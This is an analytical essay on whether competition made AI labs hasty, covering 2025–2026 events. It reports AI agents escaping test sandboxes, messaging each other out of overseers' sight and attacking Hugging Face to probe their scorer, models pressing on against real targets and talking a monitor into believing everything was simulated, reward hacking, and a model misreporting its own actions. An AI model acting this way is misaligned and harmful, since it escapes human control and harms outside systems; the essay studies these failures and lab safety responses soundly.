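In May 2024, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed international safety commitments in Seoul that included promises to be open about their safety work. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual report on its safety tests. When TechCrunch pointed this out, Google replied that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. Google published a short report about three weeks after the launch.

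xAI released Grok 4 that July, also without a safety report. Researchers at rival companies complained publicly, among them Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who called it reckless. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Its report appeared in August, about six weeks after the model.

In December 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released v3.2, a model that anyone could download and modify. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that DeepSeek's report on the model did not mention any safety tests before release. The article said the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, and that DeepSeek might have done tests without publishing them. Unlike a model that runs only on a company's own computers, one that people have already downloaded can't be withdrawn if it turns out to be dangerous.

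None of the three companies gave a rival's progress as its reason. A late report is a weaker sign of danger than a missing test, since a company can finish its tests on time and write them up afterwards. The delay still matters, because the public is using the model before outsiders can check the tests.

Transformer also reported that OpenAI had declared a "code red" that month in response to Google's Gemini 3. According to The Wall Street Journal, Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, within two weeks. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped focus resources but that the model had been in development for many months. The projects Altman put off were products, so this is clear evidence that OpenAI hurried, but not that it skipped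 a precaution.

When the companies or their staff gave a reason for hurrying, it was usually a rival's product or conduct. The Cyprus Mail reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's wish to go public was also partly behind the pace of their releases in 2026. This is better evidence for the general claim that competition lowers safety than for the claim that a race becomes more dangerous when its goal is near.

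### The attack on Hugging Face

Before releasing a model, laboratories test how well it can break into computer systems, to learn what safeguards it needs. In these tests, agents (copies of the model that work on their own with software tools) attack practice targets inside a sandbox, a computer environment that is supposed to be sealed off. In the summer of 2026, it emerged that some of these agents had broken into real systems outside the sandbox.

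OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the most serious case to training in May, when agents meant to work alone began leaving messages for one another in an internal software service, and some of them reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the service. The security staff who repaired it did not know about the messages and erased them in the process. The company restarted its tests on 8 July.

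The agents were exchanging messages again that evening. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later sent three people to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in the five days after that evening. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

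Many of these agents had impossible tasks. They had found a way to cheat but reasoned that the automatic scorer would check how they got their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, its scorer did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios. They also broke into part of OpenAI's network. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible.

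OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last warning we get. In *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, Rai (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had also attacked a public software library in May, two months before they reached Hugging Face. Outside researchers disclosed the May attack only in September.

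### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed.

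| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | Recognized that the company was real but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation |
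| Internal research model | Broke into an unconnected company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The office of U.S. Representative Casar complained that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic had started looking only after its rival's announcement. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

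Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational mistakes than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to treat them as exercises. It withdrew that description in September. When it reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger clues that the internet was real, the model usually continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by luck, because it continued in most of the reruns.

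Anthropic wanted to tell the public quickly, which limited its analysis, and it later admitted that it had made its first claims too strongly. The haste was reasonable, but it left the first account more reassuring than the evidence justified.

### Haste, or not knowing how?

Both companies could have contained their agents better with methods they already had. OpenAI used software to monitor models' written reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately run the tests with fewer safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. That is a good reason to leave out safeguards that block the model, but monitoring that only alerts a human would not have spoiled the measurement.

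Anthropic likewise believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Existing methods were enough to check the connection before the tests began.

However, a company can neglect a known precaution without being in a hurry. OpenAI blamed gaps in its monitoring and its failure to act on early warnings, and did not name time pressure as a cause. It restarted the tests soon after the July repair, which looks hasty, but it said this happened because the staff in charge did not yet understand what the agents had been doing.

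Wijk and colleagues can't settle the question, because they studied mainly how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July and did not review OpenAI's own investigation or its plans for preventing another attack. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

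The strongest evidence of haste comes from Anthropic's account of how it trained its models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and software rewards it for succeeding. If a task has a flaw that lets the model cheat, the training may teach it to cheat. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring 2026 it was producing practice environments "faster than our systems could vet them". Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some warnings from its automatic checks.

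Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments to see what such flaws can do. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, behaving much worse than it had before this training. Hurried training could therefore have made Anthropic's models more reckless, and the company suspects that its imperfect checks contributed to the real incidents.

Its September assessment makes that less certain. Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's habit of explaining away evidence that the internet was real. If the practice environments had directly rewarded the habit, we would expect it to have become more common during reinforcement learning, but it did not.

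According to the same assessment, Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that the models might behave this badly. When Anthropic then tried a new monitoring system on the old records, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude, as the model had, that everything was simulated. Anthropic called this field "unsettled science".

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar accident. It reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during a test for which the institute had deliberately given it access. The institute has no commercial product or competitors, which suggests that developers who were not racing could also have lost control of a model in a test, although perhaps less often.

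Haste therefore explains the failure to contain the tests much better than it explains the models' behavior. Nobody knew how to train a model that would reliably stop when it reached a real target, but the companies did know how to seal off a test and watch it, and a slower company might have done both more carefully. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* concluded that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had all but admitted that the summer's incidents were avoidable errors. Amodei thought a slower pace would leave more resources for running such operations well.

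Some people would blame haste for both, since a laboratory could wait until somebody knows how to make a model behave reliably before building a more powerful one. That is a fair criticism of the race as a whole, but by that standard every accident with a new technology would be a result of rushing. It doesn't show that a laboratory skipped a particular precaution to save time.

### Coxon and Benton resign

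Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

If Coxon is right, people at Anthropic see the danger clearly and hurry because of it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he thought the safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under. He was not saying that it was a sham.

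Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). He gained nothing from making the company's technology sound powerful, and he gave up shares that might have been worth a great deal of money.

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about ten days earlier to join METR. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier laboratory to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as serious as the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. In an interview quoted by the Cyprus Mail, he said that if companies kept going at this rate, they would not see problems fast enough to fix them. He wanted them to report accidents and near misses, disclose their progress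 on recursive self-improvement, and let outsiders check that they met minimum standards.

People who resign are likely to be more worried than those who stay, but two senior researchers who were still at Anthropic publicly supported much of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

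These researchers know the companies well, so their statements are good evidence that people inside feel the pressure the argument describes. The statements are less useful for working out how the pressure affected events in July, since a general tendency to spend too little on safety could show up in many places.

### Signs of greater care

Anthropic had accepted some delays before anyone knew about these incidents. In February 2026, it noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was learning to please an imaginary reviewer instead of doing its tasks properly. The company discarded three days of training and changed the practice environments. In April, it stopped all changes to those environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments and put those back only after fixing them.

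Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring and paused work on most new features. It had concluded that its models were becoming more attractive to attackers faster than its defences were improving. Anthropic seems to have grown more careful as the goal got closer. But it admitted that the effort had overlooked its tests, especially those run by outside partners. One of the incidents took place that April.

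OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training after the summer's incidents. Because the pauses came after the harm, they are better evidence of how the companies respond to accidents than of how careful the companies were beforehand.

Safety reports have also grown longer. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 was about 60 pages long, while Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 was 186, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The two reports cover different things, and a long report can still describe poor precautions. But Anthropic's did include information that the company might have preferred to keep quiet. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons had not run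 on conversations with contractors for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Outsiders now test more of the models. In 2025, OpenAI asked independent researchers and the American and British government institutes to examine its latest models before release, and China's Zhipu AI also used outside testers. Anthropic has credited the two institutes with materially improving its systems' security. It has since agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to staff who may share confidential information. This is a much deeper review than the six-day one METR and Redwood made of OpenAI's agents.

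The newest models may also be safer. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, while two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. This gives some support to OpenAI's claim that safety and capability can improve together, although 30 per cent is still very high and a model may behave differently in the real world.

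Companies have also kept some powerful models to themselves. Anthropic's August report described an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5 that the company had no plans to sell. Holding back a model prevents customers from misusing it, but the model may still be dangerous inside the company. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents was an internal research model, and OpenAI had never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

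## AI laboratories slowing down, July to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed part of their training and testing, a step further than withholding some models. We can therefore measure in weeks how much time they were willing to give up for safety.

Anthropic had raised the idea on 4 June, in *When AI Builds Itself*. It warned that AI might achieve recursive self-improvement within two years and called on the main laboratories to slow down or pause, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, Anthropic's pledge applied only if every rival did the same, so it requires nothing of Anthropic as long as one rival refuses. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, the two companies both slowed some of their work without an agreement, which is more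 informative than the pledge.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then restored the work in stages. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, when its new security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller runs continued, and OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that it had not paused all research, training or products.

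The attack was only one reason. On 7 August, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a frontier laboratory delaying a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

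OpenAI used the pause to seal off its training environments and extend its monitoring. Software now monitored the models' internal activity and sent anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this took about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. The monitoring will still need that computing power after the pause, and a laboratory in a hurry would be tempted to cut it back.

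In tests that imitated the conditions of the July attack, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI credited the improvement to several long-running projects, some of which began in pretraining, so the two weeks in August can't explain much of it.

The new defences failed within weeks. On 20 September, during a training exercise, an agent had to find obscure information without using the internet. When its searches failed, it looked for a way round its restrictions and sent 18 requests for help to an outside chatbot. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an automatic shut-off did not work and that staff stopped the run two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI had said in August that it expected staff to pause a run if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within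 30 minutes, so if this alert was top-priority, they took five times as long as expected.

OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, after what the company called an 11-day pause. The 11 days seem to be counted from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the affected run. It decided on the wider pause later, so most of the work probably stopped for less than 11 days.

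During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using flaws that nobody at OpenAI had known about. OpenAI repaired these flaws before restarting. This is good evidence that the pause improved safety somewhat, since a model in training could have found the same flaws.

METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

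### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, while that pause was still in force, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the report in his newsletter, thezvi. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to press on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

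Altman called the decision normal and said the model would not have been good for users. If he was right, OpenAI gave up less than it seems, because customers would have disliked the same faults that worried the safety team. The existing GPT-6 Astra was also less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base.

The decision still matters for the argument about haste, because OpenAI noticed that a model had got worse, which a company releasing models every few weeks has little time to do. It also began to write down what it would want to know before starting a large training run. Its long-term aim was a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the run is safe enough, and it proposed that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve each one. All three work for OpenAI, and Mowshowitz wanted the board to have a veto as well.

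### Anthropic's paused training and Amodei's first essay

Anthropic revealed on 31 August that it had paused some training too. After the incidents it disclosed in July, it stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused its riskier practice environments for several weeks. By then, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still paused pending manual review or better monitoring, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

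Nolan (2026) noted that Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause. Both companies announced their pauses weeks after starting them, which limited the effect on rivals, who couldn't respond to a pause they didn't know about.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it wanted the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Amodei set out such a mechanism on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarizes. He thought AI was starting to speed up its own development, and that within six to twelve months misaligned agents might be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted to slow progress enough for safety work to keep up,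 but not to halt it, and thought that "even an extra year or two" before models became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier laboratory gives independent evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's.
2. Laboratories in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

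Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Embedded evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, check whether the company follows its stated practices, and report incidents. Amodei later compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. They could also make the second step easier, because having an evaluator inside each company would reduce the secrecy that undermines restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

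Altman agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk and Hassabis also expressed support. But Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult without the government's help. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products can break competition law, so even companies that want to coordinate a slowdown may have to act separately. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint body to set safety standards by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz.

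### Six weeks, 14 days and 90 days

On 30 November, Amodei published the second part of his essay. In it, he announced two steps that Anthropic was taking alone and proposed a law that would apply to everyone.

Anthropic took the first step by delaying the pretraining of its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers anyone would need to copy it. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, was moving more than 100 other employees, and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei admitted that smaller research projects, which continued, would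 make up for some of the lost time.

The second step was an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. During the wait, staff can still use the model for safety and security research once they have confirmed that it is safe to use inside the company, according to Mynavi News.

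Amodei wanted Congress to impose a longer version of this wait, 60 to 90 days, on every frontier laboratory and to let a government agency extend it. He compared the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. Without it, recursive self-improvement could accelerate until people no longer understand the systems they use. A wait between models gives researchers time to study each one before it influences the next.

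The wait delays a laboratory's research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers go on working with the older model. Suppose the new model would let them work *k* times as fast. During a wait of *w* days, they do work that would take *w/k* days with the new model, so the wait sets them back by *w*(1 − 1/*k*) days.

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
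|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The speeds are invented, but they show why the rule might slow laboratories down. It hardly delays a laboratory whose new model is only a little more useful than the old one, but delays it by nearly the full required wait when AI does most of the research. The rule would therefore have the most effect when recursive self-improvement is closest, without anyone having to agree on how close it is.

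Companies would also have a reason to evade it at that point. A laboratory could build its next model from one that falls just below whatever threshold the law sets, or describe capability research as safety research. Much safety work does improve capability, as OpenAI has long said, so even an honest company might struggle to distinguish the two.

The wait for new models was the fourth of five principles. Amodei also called for risk assessments before training and internal use, independent testing, embedded evaluators, and powers to stop models whose safeguards do not match their abilities. He wanted states to remain free to set stricter rules.

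### What a six-week delay costs

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

A six-week delay cuts a three-month (13-week) lead by 46 per cent, to seven weeks. If smaller projects make up a third of the lost time, the company loses only four weeks and stays nine weeks ahead. If nothing makes up the time and the company, still dissatisfied in January, waits another seven weeks, it loses its whole lead. A company that is level with its rival when it stops for six weeks is six weeks behind when it restarts.

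This calculation assumes that the rival keeps its pace, and that a week lost now is worth the same as a week lost later. The second assumption is doubtful if AI is speeding up AI research. According to Tech Trenches, METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated in November that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. At double the speed, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a 12-week delay would have before. But the leader's rivals would gain less from the delay if they have not sped up as much.

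The delay could also protect Anthropic's lead. If a rival steals the weights of Anthropic's next model, the lead disappears at once, so six weeks spent making theft harder might be worth more to the company than six weeks of faster training. Even a selfish company would therefore choose part of the delay. It would have less reason to delay for alignment work, because much of the benefit would go to people outside the company.

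For the public, the value of a six-week delay depends on how much it improves safety. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. Gaining even one year would take almost nine delays of this length, and all the leading laboratories would have to delay too.

Anthropic's earlier delay to Mythos was longer. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Holding back a finished model loses sales as well as time, but Anthropic could still use it for research. A delay in pretraining holds up the research itself, so six weeks sets a company back more than a release delay of the same length.

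### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Altman and Brockman proposed a limit on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argued that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if nobody could understand it.

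To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough for the next one. The first requirement would cover how well people can monitor a model, because monitoring has become harder as models have improved. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said that models may come to do more of their computation without writing out their reasoning, which would leave monitors less to read.

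OpenAI suggested measuring progress mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as an even choice among ten possible next pieces of text, so lower is better. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that OpenAI called perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and promised to publish its own results, though they are commercially sensitive.

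Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at acting on its own without making it much better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss the abilities that caused the trouble in July. OpenAI wanted to use other tests alongside it.

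A limit of this kind could remove the usual reason to rush near the end, because a laboratory would gain little by being the first to reach a limit that none may exceed. But everyone would have to believe that the limit will hold. OpenAI proposed no number, date or enforcement body, whereas Amodei asked Congress for an agency with power to stop a model. Without such an agency, OpenAI's limit depends on voluntary restraint, which OpenAI said puts careful companies at a disadvantage. In Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, OpenAI said it wanted an industry in which many companies can succeed instead of a race with a single winner. If the companies expected that, they would have less reason to race even without a limit.

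### Can outsiders tell that anyone slowed down?

Nobody outside Anthropic saw its original schedule or will see when pretraining begins, so Tech Trenches calls the delay "a pause you cannot see". Anthropic itself decides when its security is good enough. It has not said that anyone will check the 14-day wait or publish a record of how its staff used the model.

Anthropic had already mentioned the delay on 26 October in its share prospectus, which said it had put off pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". False statements in a prospectus can lead to legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something. But the company told investors that safety measures could slow it down and cost it revenue, and five weeks later it presented the same delay to the public as leadership on safety.

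Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion. They rose about 7 per cent on the morning of Amodei's second essay. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, though they evidently did not panic. The timing is a reason to doubt Anthropic's motives, but the company could have impressed investors without delaying its most important project.

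Anthropic also kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. These releases are consistent with the delay in pretraining, which affects models that customers would not have seen until 2027, but they show how little the company gave up in the months around its listing. On 30 November, Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and outsiders will be able to see whether it keeps to the pause.

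Embedded evaluators could settle most of these doubts by confirming the old schedule and monitoring the new one. In his review of the second essay, also in thezvi, Mowshowitz says that the laboratories have not given evaluators full employee access because they want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic also removed from METR's published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An evaluator who sees everything but is allowed to publish little can still reassure a regulator, but the public and rival companies have to rely more on trust.

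Critics also suspect that Anthropic wants rules its smaller competitors can't afford. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. A draft of a bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October, and it was much weaker than the essay. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, though Anthropic said it would revise that part. Anthropic may want both a safer industry and a more convenient law, and the bill it finally supports will be better evidence of its aims than either essay.

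### Did anyone follow?

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic could also hold back further top models, since Opus 5.5 was clearly ahead. The pause would last until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. He did not ask Anthropic for a public promise, because of the legal risk.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 within six weeks. By then, Google had begun releasing its Gemini 4 models. It released four between mid-October and 18 November, and said the last one led a ranking of coding agents. Anthropic may have thought it had lost its lead, in which case even Mowshowitz's proposal would have allowed it to release Mythos 5.2.

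Google must have started training these models well before it launched them, so the launches don't prove that it ignored the call to slow down. But a laboratory that pauses in November may still lose customers as its rival releases better models, no matter when the rival trained them. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace.

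The companies copied each other most readily when doing so required the least sacrifice. OpenAI took only hours to match the promise to admit evaluators, but it responded to Anthropic's six-week delay by proposing shared limits. These few cases give no reason to expect more than the partial response Gan's model predicts.

### Could the United States slow down without losing to China?

President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei himself opposed a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, and said that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. He thought American laboratories were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

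Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that America needs a comfortable lead so that it can use some of it for safety work at the most dangerous stage. This assumes that China is racing hard and could catch up, particularly by stealing American secrets, and that whoever leads will be willing to slow down for safety. Anthropic's delays show that a leader can be willing, but Anthropic can use only its own lead over the next American company, which may be a few weeks. The American laboratories share a much larger lead over China, which they can use only if they all slow down. This is the best reason to require a wait by law instead of relying on voluntary ones, and it is also why Trump's refusal matters so much.

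If each new model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait under such a law would set American companies back 45 days per generation. Even if Chinese companies lost no time, a six-month lead would cover about four such waits and a twelve-month lead about eight. The lead looks large enough for one wait, but a permanent rule would require China either to slow down too or to depend on American progress for its own.

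How much a slowdown would shrink the American lead over China may depend heavily on how much Chinese laboratories copy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means accepting models one or two years behind the best American ones and concentrating on using them in factories, robots and weapons. It estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, and says that new methods soon spread between the two countries. If Chinese laboratories learn mainly by copying, they will have less to copy when American laboratories slow down, so the lead will shrink by less than the delay. If they were making the same discoveries independently, it would shrink by the full delay. Amodei wanted tighter controls on chips and on copying American models, partly to keep the lead large enough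 to slow down safely.

One argument for going faster is that winning the race would end the uncertain period sooner. This holds only if the loser gives up, or can no longer do harm, once somebody else has superintelligence. It also assumes that the danger comes from the length of the race. If most of the danger comes from untested steps in capability, going faster means facing the same danger in less time, with fewer chances to correct a mistake.

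Brundage doubted that Bostrom's race model fitted reality, but he still took the danger of countries racing seriously. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that treating AI as a zero-sum contest with autocracies makes people more likely to cut corners on safety and security. He expected the West to stay ahead of China but thought China had enough computing power to build very capable systems, so the two would need to cooperate. He assumed less about China than Aschenbrenner did, and nothing in 2026 contradicts his assumption. Yet the competitors that Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause were other AI companies in general, and the pressure that OpenAI and Google responded to came mostly from American products, so better relations with China would leave much of that pressure in place.

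Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued more broadly in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and makes safety research less likely to succeed. They added that the winner may not be able to dominate the loser completely. They thought cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, could secure most of the benefits at much lower risk. Their argument requires a rival that would feel threatened enough to retaliate if it were losing but would still accept a deal. Both can be true of the same rival, since a country that fears losing has a reason to negotiate.

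The first Chinese response came from Global Times, a state newspaper, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. But Amodei had combined his call for restraint with tighter restrictions on Chinese access to chips, so the response doesn't show how China would answer an offer to slow down without those restrictions.

All these arguments change if China is not racing towards superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten argues that China's leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, since they would otherwise hardly accept being a year or two behind. If so, the United States could slow down at little risk, and racing would repeat the mistake that Belfield found in the atomic bomb and missile races. But China's leaders could change their minds, and an American government that announces a race it intends to win gives them a reason to do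 so.

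## Experiments and large samples on haste, rivalry and risk

People remember Amundsen, Komarov and Gelsinger because of how their stories ended. Rushed projects that succeed leave few records, and so do companies that spent an extra year on tests and lost their market to a rival. A list of famous cases therefore leaves out most of the evidence about haste.

If 900 projects hurry, 100 take their time, and one in ten of each group fails, haste has made no difference to the failure rate. But a historian who studied only the 100 failures would find that 90 of them had hurried.

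The same problem affects the details of a single case. We can judge how alarming the unfinished engineering orders on the Apollo 1 spacecraft were only if we know how many were outstanding on spacecraft that flew safely.

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who faces which conditions and record what every participant does. A large sample can avoid it too if it includes the uneventful cases.

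### Goal, rival or deadline

Competitors may hurry because little work remains to reach the goal, because a rival is near and could soon overtake them, or because a deadline is near and success will be worth less after it.

When NASA sent Apollo 8 to the Moon, its goal, its rival and its deadline were all near, and nobody can tell from that flight alone which of them made managers accept more risk. The argument is about being near the goal, so evidence about rivals or deadlines supports it only indirectly.

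### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people recruited online to play a version of Han's race model. Participants played in pairs, each acting for a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

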